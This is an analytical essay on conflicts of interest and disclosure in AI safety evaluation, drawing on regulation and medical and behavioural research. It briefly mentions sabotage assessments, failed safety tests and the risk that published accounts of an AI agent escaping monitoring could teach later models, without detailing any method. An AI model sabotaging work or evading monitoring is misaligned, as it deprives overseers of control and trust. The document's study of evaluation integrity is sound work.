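### Evan Hubinger's two statements

Company staff made the most prominent recent disclosures of their beliefs voluntarily, on social media. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was one of the two internal reviewers of the pilot sabotage report, replied in support. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and added that Anthropic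 did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Hubinger also described the risk from existing models as "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), but worried that AI might soon develop and improve itself enough to threaten human existence.

These statements are compatible because they concern different systems. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI capable of improving itself without human help arrives within ten years, and a 20% chance that it would then kill everyone. That person would put the risk over the decade at 10%, even if no current model could do either.

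The two estimates can't stay far apart forever if the larger one is right, because the danger would have to come from some particular model, and the staff assessing that model would need to recognise it as dangerous. The meaning of "low" also matters. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over 20 successive models, each would carry a risk of about 0.5%. Many people would call a one-in-200 chance low, but few would accept it for human extinction. Hubinger seems to expect the risk to be concentrated in later systems, so this example doesn't represent Hubinger's view, but it shows why a company that calls a risk "low" should also give a number.

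When reading a review of one model's capacity for sabotage, it would help most to know how likely the reviewer thought that capacity was before seeing the evidence. A decade-long forecast is less useful, but it still helps. If a reviewer who is very worried about AI in general finds the case for a particular model convincing, that is more reassuring than the same verdict from someone who has never taken the danger seriously.

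Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees of AI developers tend to be more concerned. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press and express fear in private. These are insiders' impressions rather than survey results, and people who post about extinction are unlikely to be typical of their colleagues. But if Marks and Coxon are right, people who read official risk reports get a calmer picture of the authors' beliefs than the authors' colleagues do. An anonymous survey asking staff for their own probabilities could check this fairly easily.

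The statements came ten weeks before Anthropic's listing. Readers might see them as advertising for a powerful product or as candour that risked frightening investors, and knowing how many shares Hubinger owns would not settle which reading is right.

### What the EU Code and California's law require

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice covers incentives within companies most fully. Companies that sign it must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking serious risks, give those people enough resources, promote a healthy risk culture and protect whistleblowers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's examples of a healthy culture include setting incentives, and giving risk staff enough independence, to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment. Another example is an anonymous survey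 in which staff report feeling comfortable raising concerns.

The Code neither bans shareholdings nor requires anyone to declare them. A company could argue that shares give staff a long-term interest in avoiding disasters, and a regulator could argue that they encourage staff to approve releases.

It comes closer to requiring a record of beliefs. A signatory has to estimate when its models will pass the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and to explain its assumptions and methods, which may include surveys of experts. Later events can show whether this dated forecast was right. But the forecast is the company's rather than any individual's, so it may hide wide disagreement among the staff who produced it. Companies may also express their estimates of harm in words instead of numbers.

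California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting certain dangers or violations to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to each person who reports through it, and brief directors and officers on the reports every quarter. The law has no rule on these employees' shareholdings.

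The protection covers reports to officials and managers but not to newspapers, so it does not cover staff who warn the public through the press. After OpenAI fired safety staff in the autumn of 2026, Nolan (2026) observed in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, took the firings as a warning about self-regulation.

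Whistleblower rules are also poorly suited to ordinary disagreement. SB 53 generally protects employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Someone who puts the risk of a release at 3% when their colleagues put it at 0.1% may not meet either condition, and no rule in California or the EU requires the company to record that person's estimate.

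## What readers do with a disclosure

Even if everyone who assessed an AI system's risk fully disclosed their shares, donors and job offers, readers would still have to use those disclosures to decide how much to trust the findings. Researchers have tested how well students, doctors, economists and members of the public do this, but apparently not yet people who read AI safety cases.

### What a reader needs to know

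According to Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a disclosure protects people who rely on advice only if they can estimate whether and how much the conflict influenced the adviser, and then correct for that influence. They must also correct any harm the disclosure itself causes. In practice, a reader needs to know the direction and size of the bias and how much the adviser has already corrected for it.

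The same disclosure could call for very different corrections. Suppose an evaluator reports a 5% chance that a model can help with a serious cyberattack, and declares a tie to the company that made it. If the tie led the evaluator to halve the odds, the reader should raise the figure to about 10%. If it led the evaluator to divide the odds by five, the reader should raise the figure to about 21%. But if the evaluator was anxious not to look biased and doubled the odds to compensate, the reader should lower the figure to about 2.6%.

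Readers can often guess the direction of an assessor's bias, although donors from rival companies, like Transluce's, can make it unclear. The size of the bias is much harder to guess, partly because it varies with the kind of work. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) combined reviews of medical research published between 1998 and 2023. In observational studies, where researchers analyse what happened without assigning treatments, the odds of a significant result were 22.4 times higher when industry paid. The difference was much smaller in randomised trials. A likely reason is that observational research leaves more choices to the researcher. If AI assessment is similar, readers should discount a conflicted assessor's overall judgment much more than a score from a fixed test. However, a list of ties doesn't show which findings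 depended on judgment.

Barrios and colleagues also surveyed economists and the US public. Participants rated how much they believed a finding, then learned of a conflict of interest and said how it changed their trust. A $10,000 consulting fee cut trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee cut it by 44%. Trust fell by 52% when a company supplied the data and kept the right to review the paper, but rose by 12% when the company gave up that right. These percentages are rough because the researchers converted answers such as "somewhat" and "seriously" into 20% and 50%. Still, they suggest that readers of an AI evaluation would care more about a company's veto over the text, like the one Anthropic held over an earlier METR review, than about the exact size of a payment.

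Readers can also discount a paper twice for the same conflict, first when they suspect it and again when it is disclosed. Barrios and colleagues estimated that people value a conflicted paper, on average, at 61% of an otherwise identical paper without a conflict, and found potential conflicts in 39% of the papers in a leading economics journal. A reader who knew both figures should value a paper of unknown status at about 85% of an unconflicted one. Learning that it has a conflict should then lower that value by about 28%, rather than the full 39% discount, because the reader had already allowed for the possibility. Most people who read a company's own safety case probably assume that its authors own shares, so disclosing this should change their view very little.

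### The jar of coins

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested what people do when they know the direction of a conflict but not its size. They recruited 147 students either to guess the value of the coins in six jars or to advise a guesser. The jars held between $10.01 and $27.06, with an average of $18.16. Guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for a guesser to read.

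Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate. Others earned more if it was too high, and in about half of these cases the guesser saw a line in large bold type, just below the suggestion, explaining how the adviser's pay worked. The advisers also gave private estimates and earned a bonus if these were accurate. Cain's dissertation gives the averages:

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
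|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Error in the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00. Guessers moved only $2.47 further from the advice, and that increase could be due to chance. Their errors grew by $1.55. They also earned less, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

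On average, guessers went about $6 below the suggestions that came with a disclosure. That would have more than offset the $3.32 by which advisers exaggerated when nobody disclosed the conflict, but it was less than the $7.10 by which they exaggerated after disclosure. To correct properly, guessers would have had to predict how disclosure changed the advice. Researchers have since studied whether professionals react to disclosure as these students did.

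Cain acknowledges that people in this experiment tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. The average guess after disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses were further off. Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people advised on or guessed the sale prices of four houses, with much better information. This time, disclosure made guessers discount the advice significantly, which tended to make their guesses more accurate. But it also raised the advisers' average suggestion from $236,137 to $255,394.

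Telling people the direction of a bias may not help them much. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from someone trying to make them answer too high, or too low. Others learned that it was random, or that its source might have had some unspecified motive. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

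### Doctors and peer reviewers

The guessers had little to go on except the advice, but doctors who read about a drug trial can also judge how well the researchers ran it. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent US internists abstracts of trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied each trial's methodological rigour (low, medium or high) and whether the abstract named a drug company as the funder, the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or no funder.

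The doctors recognised the differences in rigour. MDedge reports that they said they were 36% less likely to prescribe a drug tested in a low-rigour trial than one tested in a medium-rigour trial. They were 32% less likely to prescribe when the abstract named a company as the funder than when it named no funder. Barrios and colleagues report that the doctors were about half as willing to prescribe after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one.

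The doctors marked down good and bad trials by similar amounts, Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012). This worried the researchers, who thought a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant" of its credibility (quoted by the Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) sided with the doctors.

Both views have some merit. Readers can't tell from an abstract whether a company ran other trials and hid them, so some doubt about even a rigorous company trial is reasonable. But if sponsorship distorts observational research far more than randomised trials, as Barrios and colleagues found, readers who lower their trust in all sponsored studies equally are probably too harsh on the most rigorous work and too lenient on the rest.

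Peer reviewers responded quite differently in a trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, reported in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019). Over almost four years and 1,480 manuscripts, the journal sent authors' conflict-of-interest declarations to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers. The main analysis compared reviewers who saw the declarations with reviewers of the same manuscript who did not.

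The average rating on a five-point scale was 2.74 when raters saw the declarations and 2.70 when they did not. For papers whose authors declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −0.05 to 0.26. If seeing the conflicts lowered these ratings, the effect was probably tiny. The interval was wider for the 115 papers with commercial funding, from −0.24 to 0.30, but it still excluded a fall of 0.4 points, which is about how much the journal's editors had said would change their decision.

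In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who had received the declarations remembered them. Reviewers strongly believed that they could correct for a conflict once they knew about it, but they didn't seem to do so. John and colleagues point out that nobody had told reviewers whether a serious conflict should lead them to recommend rejection, look harder at the methods or consult another expert. Michael Callaham, the journal's editor-in-chief and a co-author of the study, told Carnegie Mellon University that even experienced reviewers usually can't describe an effective way to respond.

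The declarations did not lower reviewers' ratings of a manuscript's writing or the importance of its question, which one could defend, since a conflict doesn't make either worse. But the declarations also did not lower ratings of whether the results supported the conclusions or whether the authors interpreted them objectively.

Two other medical trials found little effect. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* found that disclosing company funding did not change how Dutch psychiatrists judged an invented drug trial, even though they were critical of the industry. Psychiatrists who took company money found the trial more credible. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence of a large effect on family doctors' confidence in a trial's conclusions.

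There is some evidence that disclosure affects real decisions. Barrios and colleagues cite research by Leuz and others on a database of important new studies for family doctors. Disclosing an author's conflict of interest made the database 7% to 16.5% less likely to include the paper. Barrios and colleagues think these figures understate the loss of trust, because people may be reluctant to punish a powerful colleague.

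### Following advice that one trusts less

People can also correct their beliefs without changing their behavior. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain offered passersby in Pittsburgh a choice between two dice rolls for small prizes. Almost everyone who chose alone preferred roll A. In the experiment, a stranger acting as adviser recommended a roll to each chooser. In most cases, the adviser would win something only if the chooser took roll B. The chooser saw all the prizes and decided in front of the adviser.

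The share of choosers who took roll B was 42% when advisers kept quiet about their interest and 76% when they disclosed it. Among choosers whose adviser recommended B, those told of the interest trusted the advice less, but felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. With more valuable prizes, the share taking the worse roll still rose, from 30% without disclosure to 75% with it. The top prize, however, was only a $50 voucher.

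The pressure was weaker when someone else made the disclosure. In one experiment, 77% of choosers took the worse roll when the adviser disclosed the conflict personally, 60% when the experimenters disclosed it with the adviser's knowledge, and 43% when they disclosed it without the adviser's knowledge. The pressure also eased when choosers could reconsider alone. Of those who decided in front of an adviser who had disclosed, 71% first took the worse roll, but only 41% stuck with it in private.

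Sah, Loewenstein and Cain later found, in *Insinuation Anxiety*, another reason people follow advice despite a disclosed conflict of interest. People worried that refusing would look like an accusation of bias. The worry arose whether the conflict was large or small and whether or not the law required the disclosure, but it was weaker when a third party disclosed the conflict.

These experiments were set up so that following the advice was usually a mistake. In real life the adviser may be right, and a disclosure that made people reject good advice would also do harm. Loewenstein also co-wrote the jar, peer-review and dice studies. Much of this evidence therefore comes from one circle of researchers, and replications by others would be valuable.

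### Why the results differ, and who reads a safety case

Attention probably explains much of the difference between Kesselheim's doctors and John's reviewers. The doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding, and they read three abstracts with varying funding statements. The reviewers had a whole manuscript to assess and got the declaration in a separate email. John and colleagues note that information about conflicts had no effect on credibility in an earlier study that showed participants only one abstract, which made its purpose less obvious. They also suggest that doctors know the "correct" response is to distrust company-funded research, and may give it when they know they are in a study.

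The effect of a disclosure also depends on how clearly it reveals that the advice is bad. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Declarations in AI evaluations are much vaguer, and the assessor is usually sincere.

No recent meta-analysis settles how readers respond to conflict disclosures. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) comes closest, covering 129 datasets and more than 17,000 people. They studied how far people move towards advice and found that only information suggesting how good the advice was independently predicted this. A disclosure might therefore have more effect if it explained how a conflict could have affected a particular finding, though they did not test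 that.

Like the guessers, a journalist covering a redacted safety case has much less private information than the assessor and will find the published figure hard to ignore. The journalist can at least call a critic, which the guessers could not. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that disclosing a conflict could make a blogger seem more expert and so more persuasive, though the effect was weaker when readers stopped to think about it. A journalist or other reader might likewise take "consulted for OpenAI" mainly as evidence that someone understands OpenAI's models.

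Kesselheim's doctors most resemble a regulator that works from summaries and has to decide whether to act. A regulator that had just set up a disclosure scheme would be looking for conflicts, as the doctors were, and might mark down careful and careless company tests alike. It could avoid this by deciding in advance how to respond to each kind of conflict. For example, if an assessor had a large shareholding, someone without one could repeat the key test. John and colleagues suggest something similar for journals, which could bring in an extra reviewer or an expert in methods. The regulator would then only need to know that a conflict was serious, without having to guess how it affected the result.

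The peer reviewers most resemble rival evaluators, who can read the full technical case and may think they have already allowed for any conflict of interest. Rivals may also be too forgiving of ties common in their own field. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, a $1 million consulting fee to the author of a study on financial trading cut trust by 36% among economists who study industries and competition, but by only 15% among financial economists. But an evaluator competing for the same contracts might want to find fault.

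Company directors are the readers most exposed to the pressure that Sah and colleagues found. A head of safety who would lose millions if a model were delayed might disclose this to the board and then recommend releasing the model. The directors would have to decide in front of a colleague they will meet again next month. They have legal duties and far more at stake than a gift voucher, so the effect could be weaker. But it would be easy to have someone else circulate the declarations beforehand and to let the directors vote in private.

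### Publishing the evidence instead

Readers have difficulty correcting for an assessor's interests, which strengthens Cotra's case for letting them see the evidence. Cotra argues that evaluators can't simply verify companies' safety claims, because the science of whether humans could lose control of AI is too immature and most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. In Cotra's view, evaluators should instead investigate the main questions about risk themselves, as scientists would.

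Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn what their competitors do about safety in enough detail to try it themselves, which is hard to arrange privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from faster progress, could join the debate on safety standards. And other experts could see which evaluators do good work, making it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly ones.

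Suppose an evaluator with a large shareholding dismisses 30 failed safety tests as harmless. If readers see only the conclusion and the shareholding, they have to guess whether the evaluator was biased. Publishing the 30 test transcripts would let them judge the failures for themselves, and the shareholding would matter much less. The doctors in Kesselheim's study could tell strong methods from weak ones, which is some reason to think readers can make such judgments.

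Evaluators also choose what to investigate, so publishing their evidence would not reveal everything. Cotra concedes that limited time and companies' intellectual property will keep transparency incomplete. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, for example, explained its methods but did not include its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as Cotra can. That may be true of its main conclusions, but readers can't check how much the results depended on the prompts and code without seeing them.

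Trade secrets are a harder problem. The first benefit Cotra expects from publishing evidence is that competitors will learn from it, which companies often want to prevent. The conflict is smaller for safety methods than for ways of making models more capable, because a company loses little if a rival copies its system for detecting misbehaviour, and everyone may be safer. But evidence about how fast a company is progressing can reveal its methods, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence about its pace that METR found most informative.

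Security concerns can also justify redacting evidence about safety, because the evidence that best shows how serious a risk is may also be the most dangerous to publish. Full transcripts from a test of whether a model will help with biological weapons might give readers some of that help. An account of how a misbehaving AI agent escaped monitoring could teach people, or later models trained on the text, to do the same.

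Redaction can mislead readers even when everything left in the report is accurate. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability that a model is dangerous. The published evidence is twice as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe, and the redacted evidence, which is independent of the published evidence, is five times as likely. The published evidence alone would raise the reader's estimate to 18%, but all the evidence together would raise it to 53%. The evaluator could publish the likelihood ratio of five without revealing the evidence behind it, but readers would then have to trust the evaluator's judgment again, and would have reason to ask about the evaluator's ties and prior.

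A second evaluator could check that judgment by reading the redacted material and publishing a separate likelihood ratio. If the second evaluator put the ratio at 1.5 instead of 5, the same reader would end at 25%, and would know that the two evaluators disagreed about evidence nobody else could see. This wouldn't help much unless someone other than the company chose the second evaluator and the company let both evaluators publish their numbers.

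## What disclosure does to those who must disclose: evidence from medicine

Readers struggle to correct for a conflict of interest even when they know about it. A disclosure rule could still improve risk judgments if having to declare a conflict changes how assessors behave. The best evidence on this comes from medicine, where doctors have had to declare their ties to drug companies for years and US law also makes the companies report what they pay doctors.

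### Rules for authors, guideline panels and drug companies

For most medical researchers, disclosure means filling in a form when they submit a paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) wrote the form, and its member journals require it. On the 2009 version, described in *Uniform format for disclosure of competing interests in ICMJE journals*, authors had to report companies that had supported the work and any ties in the previous 36 months to other companies with an interest in the field. They also had to report similar ties held by their spouse or young children, and relevant non-financial ties.

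Authors had to decide what might look like a conflict. *A Disclosure Form for Work Submitted to Medical Journals* (2020) proposed a checklist instead, so that authors would list their ties and readers would decide which ones mattered. ACNR's *Author Disclosure* requires authors to report all support for the work, however old, and other ties from the past 36 months. For example, someone writing about how common high blood pressure is should list ties to any maker of blood-pressure drugs, even if the paper mentions no drug.

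ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* says that deliberately omitting a tie the disclosure form asks about is misconduct. It also says that authors should explain the sponsor's role in designing, analysing and writing up the study, and state whether they had access to the data. The committee lists intellectual beliefs among the interests that could cause a conflict, though not everyone agrees that they belong there.

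Some rules go beyond disclosure and require recusal, which means standing aside from a judgment because of a conflict of interest. The ICMJE says peer reviewers and editors should recuse themselves from papers on which they might be biased. Panels that write treatment guidelines sometimes require only partial recusal. For example, the two heart associations in Bak-Coleman's critique let members with conflicts speak but not vote.

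Barring members with conflicts of interest from voting works even if nobody can estimate how biased they are, although they may still persuade those who vote. The rule requires enough members without conflicts to hold a vote, so an AI company whose safety reviewers nearly all own its shares could hardly apply it without bringing in outsiders.

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, passed in 2010, puts the duty to report on the payer. Makers of drugs and medical devices must report what they give doctors, and the US government publishes the reports in a database called Open Payments. The original rules covered single payments above $10 and yearly totals above $100, according to Perlis and Perlis. Companies began recording payments in August 2013, and the first data came out in September 2014. *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) cites an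 official estimate that compliance costs the industry $180 million a year.

### When advisers can turn a conflict down

In the coin-jar experiment, advisers who gained from high guesses exaggerated more when they had to disclose that incentive. One explanation is moral licensing, in which advisers feel entitled to look after themselves once they have warned people about their conflict. But disclosure could also reduce bias, because people who dislike looking biased may avoid conflicts so that they have nothing to declare. The advisers in the experiment could not do this because the researchers had set their pay.

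Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested a similar game with and without that choice. Each adviser learned how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled in. The adviser's partner could see only nine of the dots, and won $5 for estimating the number of filled dots to within 10. In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, advisers earned $5 if their partner's estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive overstated the number by 92 on average, compared with 29 for those who didn't have to. Their partners' estimates were also much less accurate.

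In the second experiment, 101 advisers chose between $10 for an estimate at least 100 dots too high and $5 for an accurate one. When the choice would stay secret, 63% took the conflicted deal, compared with 33% when they would have to disclose it. Advisers exaggerated by an average of 62 dots without disclosure and 8 with it. With disclosure, 35% of partners got within 10 dots of the correct number, compared with 14% without it.

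The third experiment used 248 university alumni as advisers. Without disclosure, 39% of advisers took the conflicted deal, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory. About 24% took it when disclosure was optional but partners would find out if an adviser chose not to disclose. Under the optional rule, every adviser who turned the deal down told their partner they had done so.

Disclosure improved the advice in the third experiment because fewer advisers had a conflict. This is good evidence that disclosure makes people avoid conflicts, but there was no sign that it makes conflicted people more careful. Advisers who took the conflicted deal exaggerated by about 144 dots without disclosure and 146 with compulsory disclosure. However, people who accept a conflict they must disclose may be greedier to begin with, which could hide some restraining effect of disclosure.

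An AI evaluator might therefore turn down a consultancy with the company under assessment if they would have to declare it. But company staff can't easily give up their salaries, and outside evaluators will still need access to models. These conflicts are closer to the one in the first experiment, where disclosure made the advice worse. The sums in the game were also tiny compared with AI employees' shareholdings. In the second experiment, advisers who refused the conflict earned $1.79 on average, while those who accepted it earned $3.33.

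Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, reports studies in which disclosing an unavoidable conflict sometimes increased advisers' bias and sometimes reduced it. The result depended on whether advisers believed their role called for putting clients or themselves first, because disclosure made them more aware of that norm. Doctors have a long-established duty to their patients, but AI evaluators have had a shared standard only since December 2025, and some may not be sure whether they serve the company, a regulator or the public. Sah's finding is a reason for disclosure forms to specify whom the evaluator serves.

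Reputation may not protect against licensing either. In an experiment in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, advisers gave less self-serving advice when clients rated them, but only if they did not have to disclose their conflict of interest. The proposed explanation is that disclosure leads people to expect self-serving advice. Evaluators depend heavily on their reputations, so a routine declaration could do harm if it led readers to expect bias and evaluators to feel they had less to lose from it.

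### Prescribing after payment-disclosure laws

Researchers estimate a disclosure law's effect on prescribing by measuring the change among doctors newly covered by the law and subtracting the change over the same period among similar doctors who were not. They use this method, called difference-in-differences, because they can't randomly assign disclosure laws to states. It assumes that both groups would have followed similar trends without the law.

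*Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) and *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* (Chao and Larkin, 2022) both studied a Massachusetts disclosure law that took effect in 2009. *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studied the national law, using doctors in Massachusetts and Vermont as the comparison group because those states already had disclosure laws. The national law expanded in 2021 to cover nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these two groups with doctors.

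| Study | Who was compared | Drugs | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Doctors in counties along the Massachusetts border | Branded statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics | Down 46–54%, 50–56% and 31–32% |
| Chao and Larkin | 5,730 doctors in five states | 262 drugs in nine classes | Significant fall in branded drugs |
| Li and colleagues | 1,249 doctors in border counties of five states | New prescriptions for branded statins | Down 7% |
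| Nadeem and colleagues | 1.25 million clinicians nationwide | All drugs under Medicare's prescription plan | Generic share up 0.23 percentage points |

The percentages for Guo and colleagues come from Medical Xpress' *The impact of disclosure laws on prescription patterns* (2020). For Chao and Larkin's study, UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts* reports a drop of about 4%, or 135,000 prescriptions, among doctors at Massachusetts medical schools. That article describes a smaller sample of drugs than the published abstract, so it may be based on an earlier version of the study.

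These two studies of the same law found effects that differ roughly tenfold. Guo and colleagues used claims from one large insurer and three classes of drug, while Chao and Larkin covered many more drugs, but this doesn't obviously explain such a large gap. A fall of a few percent is the safer estimate, since it rests on a wider range of drugs and is close to Li and colleagues' result for the national law. The Massachusetts law also restricted some gifts and meals, so disclosure may not have caused all of the change.

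The studies agree more on timing. Chao and Larkin detected effects before Massachusetts released any data, and Li and colleagues found the clearest decline after companies had started reporting but before anyone could see the reports. Since patients and hospital managers could not yet have reacted to the figures, doctors probably changed their behaviour because they knew the figures would come out.

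It is less clear which doctors changed their prescribing. Li and colleagues found a 15% fall among the third of doctors whose prescriptions had cost the most, and Chao and Larkin's abstract also attributes the effect to heavy prescribers of branded drugs. But UCLA Anderson Review reports that heavy prescribers seemed unaffected. It also reports no significant change among the doctors who received the most from drug companies. This last finding could be true even if the abstract is right about heavy prescribers, since the two groups may not be the same doctors.

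In Guo and colleagues' study, prescriptions for generic drugs also fell, but by less. Makers of generics don't usually pay doctors, so the researchers suspect that the law made doctors more careful about prescribing in general. In the University of Michigan's *Doctors write fewer prescriptions after sunshine laws reveal drug company payments*, which covered an earlier draft of the study, Manchanda worried that doctors who monitor themselves too closely might prescribe too little. Li and colleagues, however, found little change in generic prescriptions. If Manchanda's worry is justified, an AI evaluator anxious not to look captured might likewise overstate a risk, and a disclosure rule would have changed the judgment without making it more accurate.

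Nadeem and colleagues judged the change among nurse practitioners and physician assistants too small to matter clinically. Disclosure couldn't achieve much because there was little bias to remove. These clinicians already prescribed generics about 85% of the time, and those who took company money received about $500 a year on average, compared with $2,700 for doctors.

### Fewer free lunches, larger fees

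Chen, Levonyan and colleagues (2019), in *Mandatory Disclosure*, analysed $316 million that 12 drug companies gave to 316,622 US doctors, most of which became public through legal settlements. In states with public disclosure, payments were lower among doctors who received less than $100 and higher among those who received more. Disclosure reduced payments for meals and speaking but increased payments for consulting. Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors wanted more money to make up for the damage disclosure did to their reputations, so companies dropped the doctors who were least useful to them and paid the others more.

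Some states made companies file confidential reports of their payments with officials. Payments there looked no different from those in states with no disclosure law. The comparison covers only three states with public reports and four jurisdictions with confidential ones, and other differences between them could matter. But it suggests that AI assessors would not give up many ties because a regulator had a confidential list of them. The regulator would have to act on the list, for instance by keeping someone off an assessment.

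Later studies also found that the national law affected small and large payments differently, but their findings on meals conflict. Cheng and colleagues found that four large drug companies cut back on meals for doctors, while travel payments did not change significantly in their main analysis. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* found that the number of payments to orthopaedic surgeons rose, mostly because of food and drink, though the typical payment was smaller. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2017) found that heavy prescribers kept receiving high consulting and speaking fees.

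Sah and Loewenstein argued that disclosure becomes a stronger deterrent as payments become more tempting, because bigger payments are also more embarrassing to reveal. The evidence on large fees suggests that people often accept them anyway. An AI evaluator might give up a paid talk to avoid declaring it, but far fewer people would give up a shareholding worth millions for that reason.

### Patients' trust

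Someone who refuses a conflict of interest might expect to earn trust by disclosing the refusal, and advisers who did so were trusted more in Sah and Loewenstein's second experiment. Partners who saw the disclosure rated their trust in the advice at 3.7 out of 5 if the adviser had refused the conflict and 3.1 if not.

Open Payments had a less encouraging effect on patients. In *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,388 adults who had kept the same doctor, first around the initial data release in 2014 and again two years later. On a scale from 5 to 25, patients' trust in their own doctors fell by 0.56 points and their trust in the profession fell by 0.35 points, relative to patients in the three states that already published payments.

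These are small changes, and the comparison group had only 144 people. Some earlier studies found that disclosure raised trust, and others that it lowered it. But people's trust in their own doctors fell whether or not they knew their doctor had taken money, and fewer than 5% of US adults knew about their doctor's payments. Kanter and colleagues suggest that critical news coverage may have caused alarm, in which case doctors who took no money lost trust along with the rest. AI evaluators without ties could likewise lose trust because of stories about colleagues who have them, unless the public can easily tell the two groups apart.

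### How often people leave out their ties

Open Payments also lets researchers check whether doctors' own declarations are complete. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* did this for a surgeons' conference in 2023 and 2024. Of 165 authors with significant payments, 82 had declared nothing, and another 37 had declared something but left out a company that had paid them. The study's figure of 88% for appropriate disclosure is a share of all 683 authors analyzed, most of whom had no significant payments to declare.

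Some of the omissions involved large sums. *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting* reports that authors with significant payments they had not declared had received $93,056 on average, compared with $116,447 for those who did declare. This group may include some of the same people.

The record was worse in research on pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* identified 149 American doctors who had received more than $100 in total from companies over three years. Only 28 declared a conflict, and 101 explicitly declared none. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies* found much better disclosure in studies of drugs for inflammatory bowel disease, where 89 of the 116 authors with relevant ties disclosed them all. The two papers define a relevant payment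 differently, so the gap between their results may exaggerate the difference in honesty.

A mismatch doesn't prove that anyone lied, because companies' records may contain mistakes and authors may forget a payment or think it irrelevant. In the mesh research, 54 of the doctors who had not declared a conflict had received no more than $1,000. An author who hides a payment hands in the same form as an author who never had one, so the researchers could count the omissions only because the payers had to report as well. Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2012) could check authors' declarations even before the national law, in *Characteristics of physicians receiving large payments from pharmaceutical companies*, because payment data from seven drug companies were already public.

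### Who could file a matching report on AI evaluators

AEF-1 relies on evaluators to report their own ties, and no public database lets readers check their answers. AI companies could fill much of this gap by publishing every fee, donation, share grant and consultancy they give to an outside evaluator or its staff. They could also state the value of free model access, such as METR's "significant free tokens". This should cost far less than Open Payments, which covers hundreds of thousands of doctors, because the AI Evaluator Forum has only twelve member organisations.

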